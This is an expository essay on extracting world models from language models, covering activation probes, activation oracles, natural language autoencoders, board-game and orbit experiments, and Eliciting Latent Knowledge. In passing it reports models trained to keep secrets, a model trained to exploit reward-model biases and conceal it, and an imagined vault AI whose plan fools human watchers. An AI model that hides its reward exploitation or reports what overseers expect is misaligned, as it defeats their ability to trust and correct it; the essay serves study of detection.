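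A control task still can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. GPT-3 might represent that a writer has weak kidneys without this affecting what it predicts about nausea. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations. She can add a multiple of $w$ to them midway through the calculation and see whether GPT-3 then gives nausea a higher probability. She can also run GPT-3 on two versions of a post, one with weak kidneys and one with healthy kidneys, and copy activations from the first run into the second. If the prediction changes, and random directions of the same size have no effect, GPT-3 probably uses something in that direction.

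Something other than information about the kidneys might cause the network's response to the change. If most of the people with weak kidneys in the posts are old, the direction could partly encode age. A large enough change can also push the network into a state that no real post would produce, in which case its response is weak evidence of how it normally works.

Probes are useful to an auditor with a specific question. They are less useful for discovering a medical regularity that no one has noticed, because the researcher must already have a label for it.

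### Training a language model to describe activations

A more flexible approach is to fine-tune a language model to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, made training data by giving a model an instruction whose effects they could predict, such as to talk like a pirate. They recorded its activations during a conversation and had another language model write matching questions and answers, for example about the assistant's tone. This produced 16,732 examples. A second model, the decoder, receives activations $h$ and a question $q$, and training minimises

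$$-\log P(\text{answer} \mid h, q)$$

summed over the examples. A decoder could do well by simply reading the instruction back from the activations above it. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only activations from later in the conversation.

Earlier methods such as Patchscopes inserted activations into a model that had never been trained on such input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, credits LatentQA with fixing that problem, but says the decoder still may not generalize to new kinds of activations. This weakness matters a lot for the drug, because nobody could write training answers about an unknown regularity.

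In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make the skill more general by training on about a million examples of three kinds. Some came from Pan and colleagues' data. Others were existing classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle received some activations and had to predict up to 20 words or word fragments that came just before or after them. Any text can supply the answers for this last kind, so no one has to write them.

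The question to the oracle contains placeholders, and each activation vector $v$ is added at one of them. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation there, it becomes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so that activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

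### Tests on hidden and newly learned facts

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle matched or beat the best method that uses only a model's text. On the third, prompting the model to complete a phrase like "The secret is" worked better than reading its activations.

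Another test comes closer to recovering an explicit model. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and fine-tuned models on 500 texts about each person. These details form a table of 600 facts that were not in the oracle's training data. A fine-tuned model then processed only the words "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to read that person's facts from the model's activations.

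With the open models, the oracles got about 14 percent of the answers right, compared with about 5 percent for a model without oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 35 percent right, but the extra kinds of training data made no clear difference. In another team's earlier version of the test, LatentQA decoders did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of the open-ended questions correctly, so reading their activations recovered far less than asking them did. This is partly a limitation of the test, because the models weren't hiding anything and the activations over a name may not yet contain a favourite food that nobody has asked about. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the facts may not have been stored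 in a form that any tool could read reliably.

### Fabrications and answers taken from the text

The oracles often make things up. Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when they have little information. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found many answers too vague to disprove. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently invented them.

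An oracle can also give correct answers that don't come from the model's knowledge. Since much of its training consists of predicting nearby text, it can reconstruct the passage from the activations and answer as any reader would, which is called text inversion. If a post mentions dialysis, an oracle that reports that the writer has weak kidneys may have recovered the word "dialysis" and inferred the rest itself. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may already have learned a good deal about the subject. Probes have the same problem, but an oracle has far more knowledge of its own.

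More accurate descriptions don't necessarily avoid this problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony held on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as host. A description might mention only an award ceremony, or give the wrong date or host. Training on comparisons between better and worse descriptions reduced such errors, while just imitating the better ones helped only slightly. But someone studying the drug can already read the posts, and wants to know what the network has added to them.

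Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions to target what the network adds to the text. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. Along with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But they call the capability gains marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Even with further training on narrow tasks, the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes.

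They also found a simple way to filter out fabrications by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the secret-word test, accuracy without the filter was 46.6 percent. The filter kept 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of those were right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would therefore keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 right ones. That would suit an auditor looking for one secret, but it would leave large gaps in a table of facts. The filter also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, as with GPT-4o-mini's stable but inaccurate positions for music genres.

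### Natural language autoencoders

All of this training relies on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of that dependence. One network turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, giving $\hat{h}(z)$. Training the two together minimises the average of

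$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the second network does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Initial training on summarising text brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This resembles the test that learning the prior applies to Z, because a description scores well only if a reader can use it. But the reader is another network, so the two networks could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs without the summarising stage, the text became garbled even as the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the later descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information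 was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A description also scores higher for capturing whatever varies most in the activations. A small adjustment for weak kidneys could be part of the remaining 20 to 40 percent, and a description that omits it could score almost as well.

One advantage of these descriptions over an oracle is that nobody has to think of a question first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that it represented the writer as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A researcher reading the descriptions for thousands of posts about the drug might likewise notice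 a sixteenth fact that she had not thought to label.

Researchers can also edit a description to change the model's activations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, about half of the attempts worked, usually producing a second line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

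The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the edit might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not specify which number to produce. Random changes to the activations had less effect.

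These descriptions also contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

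### From single facts to a whole model

Most of these methods describe the activations from one text at a time. They might reveal that GPT-3 represents a writer as having weak kidneys, but a doctor would want the general rule connecting kidneys to side effects. Errors also accumulate when a researcher combines many answers. If an oracle gets each of an invented person's six facts right 14 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right for about one person in 130,000. Even at 35 percent, it would do so for only about one in 540.

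*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes reading the whole world model at once. If every part of a network has to use the same store of facts, those facts may share a consistent format, and someone who worked out the format could decode them all. People could then discard the rest of the network and study the world model, or build a new system on top of it. The essay acknowledges some evidence against a shared format in current language models. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it didn't mention the tower in a conversation about Rome. The essay suggests that more capable systems may store facts in a more unified way.

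A more practical way to assemble an explicit account is to give the descriptions to another AI system and have it investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, reward models (the networks that score a language model's answers in training) have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

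The investigator, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations. Without access to the training data, it worked out that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. The descriptions helped it discover what kind of thing the model had learned, but they didn't significantly increase the number of biases it found.

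The result also depended on the setup. The describing network started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the false study. But in a separate test, activation oracles that started as copies of two models with a planted quirk rarely identified the quirk, so starting from a copy doesn't guarantee success. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

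The same approach could produce a rule for the drug. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 pairs of posts that differ only in whether the writer has weak kidneys, and asks an oracle for each post whether GPT-3 predicts severe nausea. Suppose GPT-3 predicts it for 30 percent of the writers with weak kidneys and 12 percent of the others. An oracle that gave the wrong answer at random 20 percent of the time would report 38 and 27 percent. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 11 but still be easy to detect. The researcher could repeat the exercise for the other 14 facts.

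But averaging would not remove bias from the oracle's own medical knowledge. If the oracle had learned that weak kidneys usually make side effects worse, it might report a gap even if GPT-3 had none. The researcher could compare the oracle's answers with how likely GPT-3 is to continue each post with a complaint of nausea, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret. The rule might have come from the oracle, or GPT-3 might represent an effect that doesn't appear in its text, which is the kind of knowledge she was hoping to find.

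## Do language models contain small, coherent models of the world?

Reading a rule out of GPT-3's activations, or training GPT-3 to state one, can only work if GPT-3 contains a rule. The people who discussed Cotra's proposal in 2021 did not agree that GPT-3 would contain one.

### Truth plus noise

One commenter described two extremes and guessed that GPT-3 lay somewhere between them. At one extreme, GPT-3 has a good model of disease and adds human error when it imitates people. Given a post by someone who is always thirsty and tired, it might represent the writer as having undiagnosed diabetes and use this to predict that the writer will blame the weather. The commenter called this a truth-plus-noise model. Extraction would then mean getting GPT-3 to report the diabetes without adding the error.

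The other extreme is that GPT-3 has learned many things people say about thirst, but nothing in the network marks which are true. It can imitate the advice of a doctor or a crank, each in the right style, but neither is more useful to it than the other. Fine-tuning could then produce good medical advice only if the trainers supplied the truth from outside the model, and the commenter thought Cotra's project would be basically doomed in that case.

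Magfrump's view falls between these extremes. On this view, GPT-3 copies people's simpler ways of separating truth from noise, such as a nurse's rule of thumb for spotting serious complaints, so it would have a collection of narrow models with large gaps between them. The other commenter expected hidden knowledge to be spread more evenly. If GPT-3 had such knowledge in medicine, they expected it would probably have it in at least half of all comparably common professions.

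Next-word training might favour truth plus noise because storing it takes less space. Suppose 50 kinds of writer discuss 1,000 medical questions. A network that stored what each kind of writer says about each question would need 50,000 answers. If it stored one true answer per question and one error rate per kind of writer, it would need only 1,050 numbers. But this saving doesn't depend on the shared answer being true. If most writers believe that antibiotics cure colds, storing that belief as the shared answer and making an exception for doctors takes the least space. A compact model inside GPT-3 could therefore be a model of common opinion.

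Nobody has a complete, correct model of medicine, so researchers have mostly studied games, street maps and orbits. They use these to investigate the more basic question of whether a network trained only to continue sequences learns one coherent model of whatever produced them.

### Othello and chess

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or a picture of the board. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (Kenneth Li, The Gradient, 2023) reports that the trained network predicted an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before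 training. Probes that used the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, while probes on an untrained network misclassified 26.2 percent.

Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probes gave a different board, for example with a white disc on E6 instead of a black one. They compared the network's new predictions with the moves legal on the altered board, and the average error was only 0.12 squares. The method worked equally well for boards that no real game could produce, such as one with two separate groups of discs. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

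The probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes got about 20 percent of squares wrong. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that this was because Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. If one direction in the activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black disc gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. These values average to zero across all moves, so a linear probe for "black" can't use that direction to identify black discs. When Nanda probed for "mine" and "theirs", linear probes were nearly perfect. Reversing the value for one square could also make the network play as if the disc there belonged to the other player, though he tested this only on individual cases and sometimes had to adjust the method. A researcher who probes GPT-3 for weak kidneys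 could similarly miss a real representation if GPT-3 uses different categories for patients.

Li and colleagues had poor results with a network trained on about 130,000 games between people. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen suspected that this was too few games. He trained chess networks on either 16 million games from the website Lichess or 5 million games in which a strong chess engine, Stockfish, played White. After a day of training, a network with 50 million parameters played at a rating of about 1300, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying games from memory.

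Karvonen's best linear probe identified the contents of 99.2 percent of squares, choosing among the twelve kinds of chess piece and an empty square. A probe on an untrained network identified about 71 percent, probably because so many squares are empty or still hold their starting piece.

An accuracy of 99.2 percent per square means about one wrong square for every two boards. If errors were independent, the chess probe would get the whole board right about 60 percent of the time (0.992⁶⁴), and the Othello probes about a third of the time. If the chess probe tends to put a piece on the wrong square, its errors come in pairs and the figure would be about 74 percent. A single misplaced bishop can change which moves are legal, so a high score per square does not establish that the network has a sound model of the position. Karvonen also acknowledged that his evidence would be stronger if he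 had changed the activations, as Li and colleagues did, but he left that for a second post.

Chess-GPT represents the player's skill as well as the board, which is a small parallel to truth plus noise. A probe could tell players rated below 1516 from those rated above 2029 with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for a probe of an untrained network. A language model that handled medicine this way would represent both what is wrong with a patient and how much the writer understands about it. The parallel is limited because posts about illness are often wrong about the illness, while the record of a chess game is never wrong about which moves were made, even when a weak player made bad ones.

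### When different routes lead to the same place

Making legal moves is only weak evidence that a network has a coherent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

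Their own tests draw on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If the states differ, some continuation is legal after only one of the sequences, though it may have to be several steps long.

In a version of the game with two columns that hold two discs each, playing 1 then 2 (the left column, then the right) gives the same position as playing 2 then 1. A model of the game must therefore allow the same continuations after both. If it allows 1 after the first pair of moves but not after the second, it fails the compression test.

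A game that starts with 1 and a game that starts with 2 reach different positions, but both columns are still open in each, so no test of the next move alone can tell them apart. The continuation 1, 1 distinguishes them because it is legal after 2 but would put a third disc in the left column after 1. The continuations 1, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 1 also distinguish them. In the distinction test, a model should allow all three after 2 and reject all three after 1. If it does this for only two of them, its recall is 2/3. Its precision is the share of the distinctions it makes between the two positions that are correct under the rules.

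A program that allows every move passes the compression test, because it always treats equal positions alike. But its recall is zero, since it never tells different positions apart. A network therefore has to do well on both tests.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. The correct model is a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes that varied to mimic traffic, and a third from random routes. The last three rows of the table show how often the networks still produced a valid route when the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one.

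| | Shortest routes | Routes varied for traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid route, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid route, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
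| Valid route, 10% chance of a detour per turn | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of journeys that weren't in its training data, but a few detours were enough to make it fail. A probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases, even in the networks that failed the other tests, so by that measure all the networks had learned to track location.

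The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors at the same rate to directions from the true map. The map they recovered from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The compression score for random routes may sound worse than it is, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as a failure. If mismatches were independent, a network that treated 97.7 percent of continuations consistently would pass only half the time, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. The random-routes network also handled detours well. Its map was flawed but good enough for most purposes, unlike the maps of the other two networks.

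The same tests give a similar result for Othello. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* reports that the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and when its moves were replaced with random legal ones 10 percent of the time, only 5 percent of its games stayed legal. So Othello-GPT learned something very close to the rules, but only when trained on random games.

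### Opponents that look for mistakes

A test on typical games can miss positions where a network's model fails. Balogh and Jelasity therefore had programs search for such positions in chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. The strongest attacking program played White and made only legal moves. At each turn it chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

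A network is sound if it would make a legal move in every position, and none of the 24 networks was. In ordinary tests, those with the largest training sets chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. But against the strongest attacker, one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 percent of games, while one trained on 16 million Lichess games did so in only about 39 percent. The Lichess network's rate rose to 86 percent when the researchers started its games with 60 random moves. They suspect that it had seemed sound because its moves kept leading to positions like those in human games.

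Larger training sets consistently made the networks harder to attack. The evidence on random games is less clear than it was for taxi routes, since the Lichess network did better against the strongest attacker from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a network trained on good games can't tell an illegal move from a bad one, because it rarely sees either. This could help it avoid illegal moves in ordinary play even if it hasn't learned the rules. Some networks also became unreliable as soon as a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules don't change at that point, so these networks can't have been relying on the position alone.

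Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the networks use the board that probes find. One of their attacks targeted the probe instead of the network's choice of move. When this attack led the Lichess network to make an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19 percent of the time. In most cases, then, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the network's move. Training networks to report the board as well as predict moves made little difference to how sound they were.

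This may not contradict the Othello interventions, because the two experiments involved different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where a network may already have used it to compute a move. Nanda found that Othello-GPT had computed the board by its fourth layer and used it in later layers. Intervening in the middle layers of the chess networks would be a fairer test of whether they use the board.

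### Trying to get Newton's law out of a network

The experiment closest to magfrump's idea comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network to predict orbits, fine-tuned it to output forces, and fitted an equation to what it produced. The small explicit model they hoped to find was Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them:

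$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets whose positions were recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variance, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps in a solar system it had never seen.

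The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1 percent of the true forces. Its predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test, they used the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, along with two known values from each of 1,000 test systems. The network needed those two values because a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions don't reveal the force on it. Only the distance varied within a system, so given a force of 8 units at a distance of 1, the network just had to work out that the force was 2 units at a distance of 2.

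To turn the predictions into an equation, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and got a different law each time.

| Sample | Fitted law (force is proportional to) | Effect of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ | Falls to a quarter |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ | Erratic, with a second factor that grows |
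| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | None |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | None |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | Swings up and down |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | None |

None of these approximates Newton's law. None multiplies the two masses, and three leave out distance. Those three can only give values between 0.54 and 1, whereas under Newton's law, moving a planet ten times as far from its sun reduces the force on it to 1 percent. When the researchers repeated the exercise with pairs of bodies of similar mass, they got $m_1/e^r$, which does weaken with distance.

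Symbolic regression could find the right law. The researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict each force from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The program had an easier job than the network, which had to infer that information from a list of positions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A more mundane explanation is that its force predictions were so inaccurate that the search returned whichever formula happened to fit. In either case, a scientist who didn't already know Newton's law would have learned nothing about gravity from these equations, even though the network predicted orbits almost perfectly.

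The researchers found similar weaknesses in a much smaller world, a line of up to five positions on which a walker steps left, steps right or stays put. Several kinds of network learned to predict only legal steps. The researchers then gave each position a random label, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled walks, and checked whether they gave the same label to different walks that ended at the same position. The networks did well when the line had very few positions but worse as it got longer. On the five-position line, a network of the type used in language models scored 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is discouraging for magfrump's drug network, which has far more than five states.

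In Othello, the networks tended to confuse different boards on which the same moves were legal. They seemed to represent just enough of the board to find a legal move. What they had learned still helped with new tasks. A network fine-tuned to tell which colour had more discs was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that had not first learned to predict moves.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

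The orbit network might have had a coherent model that wasn't Newton's. Before Newton explained orbits by forces, Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses, and anyone who works out a planet's ellipse can predict its path without calculating a force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that such networks do roughly this once their training has been improved in two ways.

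One problem was how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this, and it can't apply an inverse-square law without accurate distances. They instead gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to them during training so that the networks would learn to recover from errors in their own predictions.

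The other change was to how much of the orbit a network could see. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position from only the last two:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun, whose mass is $M$. When a network had access to only two positions, linear probes could read the force from its activations with an R² of 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. When a network had access to 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

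So the failure to find Newton's law doesn't show that a network has learned only unrelated shortcuts. But the networks that saw more of the orbit also predicted it more accurately, so a developer who wanted the best predictions would choose a network that had learned ellipses. Similarly, in the drug example, a network that sees months of a patient's posts might predict her symptoms well by extending the pattern of her nausea, without representing anything about her kidneys. A doctor couldn't use that network to predict what would happen if she started dialysis.

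Liu and colleagues had an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues. Every sun in Liu's orbit data has the same mass, so a network could learn how force depends on distance without learning anything about mass. Liu and colleagues also had to know in advance to probe for force. They acknowledge that the network contains the force but doesn't output Newton's equation, and that extracting such a law automatically remains an open problem.

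### From small networks to language models

Several of these studies suggest that the range of the training data matters more than the skill of the people or programs that produced it. Models trained on random taxi routes learned a better map than those trained on shortest routes, and models trained on random Othello games learned the rules better than those trained on championship games. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) extends this to language models fine-tuned on example plans. It tested whether probes could read the state of the world at each step, and whether the models gave high probability only to valid sequences of actions. Data that covered many states, such as random walks, generally gave better results, both on problems like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

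This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract a model of side effects, because nobody can generate random sequences of medical events. Karvonen similarly pointed out that programmers can't produce computer code by choosing at random among all legal programs. The nearest equivalent to random games for the drug would be detailed accounts from all kinds of patients, including those who felt fine. But patients who felt fine rarely post about it, so a language model's training text resembles the championship games more than the random ones.

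More data and larger networks may compensate for some of this. Karvonen's chess networks learned from ordinary human games when they had enough of them, and Balogh and Jelasity's networks improved with more data of every kind. Language models have far more parameters than any network in these experiments, and their training text often states rules that a chess network has to infer, such as how a bishop moves. A network also doesn't have to be dedicated to a game to learn it. Karvonen fine-tuned GPT-2 on an equal mix of web text and chess games, and it learned to play chess while still producing plausible prose.

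The direct tests on language models are less encouraging, though they are few and mostly old. The 2024 study gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21, and scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. Current models are much more capable and might well do better, but these results are a reason not to infer a coherent world model from correct answers alone.

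In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force test on three reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the equations fitted to them were simpler than the orbit network's but still wrong. All three models can state Newton's law, which is a small explicit model, but they failed to apply it to the numbers.

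## Does fine-tuning bring out what the model knows or what people expect to hear?

The three reasoning models could state Newton's law but didn't apply it to a planet's orbit, so a language model can contain a rule without using it. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to make a model use the rule, but training rewards the model for its answers, and when people give the reward, the answers only have to satisfy those people.

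### Training a judge and pleasing it

In the 2021 discussion of Cotra's proposal, the commenter who had described truth plus noise also suggested a plain recipe for getting at whatever GPT-3 knew:

1. People read many of GPT-3's answers and mark each one as smart and helpful or not.
2. Researchers train a second network, the judge, to reproduce those marks, starting from features that GPT-3 has already learned.
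3. They fine-tune GPT-3 to score as highly as possible with the judge.

This is roughly the method Stiennon and colleagues had used to train a model to summarise, but applied to all kinds of questions. The commenter doubted that it would extract everything or extract it well, but saw no reason to think it would extract nothing.

That seems right for knowledge that GPT-3 already shows sometimes. Suppose 20 percent of its replies about the drug warn people with weak kidneys, and judges prefer a reply with the warning to one without it 60 percent of the time. This slight preference is enough for training to make the warning more common, even if the judges don't know the rule. The medical content comes from GPT-3.

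The commenter also expected the fine-tuned model to combine its skills. If it was good at diagnosis and dietary advice, and GPT-3 could already work out which diets suit which illnesses, it should be able to fit its advice to a patient's illness. Magfrump had assumed that each added skill multiplies the size of the network needed, so a model could have two skills and still be far from able to combine them. The commenter replied that networks reuse what they learn on one task for another, and Magfrump largely conceded.

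Neither argument covers a rule that the judges would not recognise. Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions, and the judges are confidently wrong about 20 of them. A model that answers from its own better knowledge agrees with the judges on 980 questions, while one that predicts what they think agrees on all 1,000, so training favours the second model.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

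Christiano described the two possible outcomes in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Ideally, there is a simple way to translate what the model knows about the world into words, and training finds it. But the model could just as naturally learn to predict how a person would answer, which would score just as well on any question people know the answer to.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the start of a video from the vault's camera and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions that lead to a video people like. A plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake could also lead to a video people like. But the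 predictor can only predict that video by working out that there will be a fake, so the information people want is somewhere inside the predictor.

To get the information out, the researchers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. A direct translator would learn which of the predictor's variables correspond to the diamond. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator would use only the actions and the predicted video, and answer with what a person would conclude from them.

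A reporter attached to GPT-3 for the drug could go wrong in the same way:

| Patient | GPT-3 represents | Judges believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak kidneys, high dose | Severe | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Healthy, low dose | Mild | Mild | Mild | Mild |
| A combination of facts that medicine has missed | Severe | Mild | Severe | Mild |

Only the first two rows can go into the training data, and the reporters are identical on those rows. The third row is the reason for extracting a model. So the problem is worst for the kind of rule Magfrump had in mind, and it may hardly matter to a researcher who only wants GPT-3 to repeat the textbook reliably.

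### Which one is easier to learn

When two reporters fit the data equally well, training tends to find the simpler one, which Christiano suspected in 2021 would be the simulator. A network that predicts the world well already models people, since they are part of the world. Training only has to locate the part of the network that predicts what a labeller will write to produce a simulator, while a translator needs rules that connect the network's variables to the whole of ordinary language.

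In his illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits, the simulator adds 1,000 and the translator adds 10,000. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a solution, the 9,000-bit gap means training has virtually no chance of finding the translator instead of the simulator.

Christiano's proposed remedy was to offset the bits needed to specify the translator by training a network with both kinds of output in two stages. The first stage fixes both outputs and half of the world model, which takes half a trillion plus 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the other half, including how people use words, on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of carefully checked questions. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible models of people would use words in a way that matches the translator. The condition then supplies 10,000 of the bits needed to specify the second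 half, so the total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

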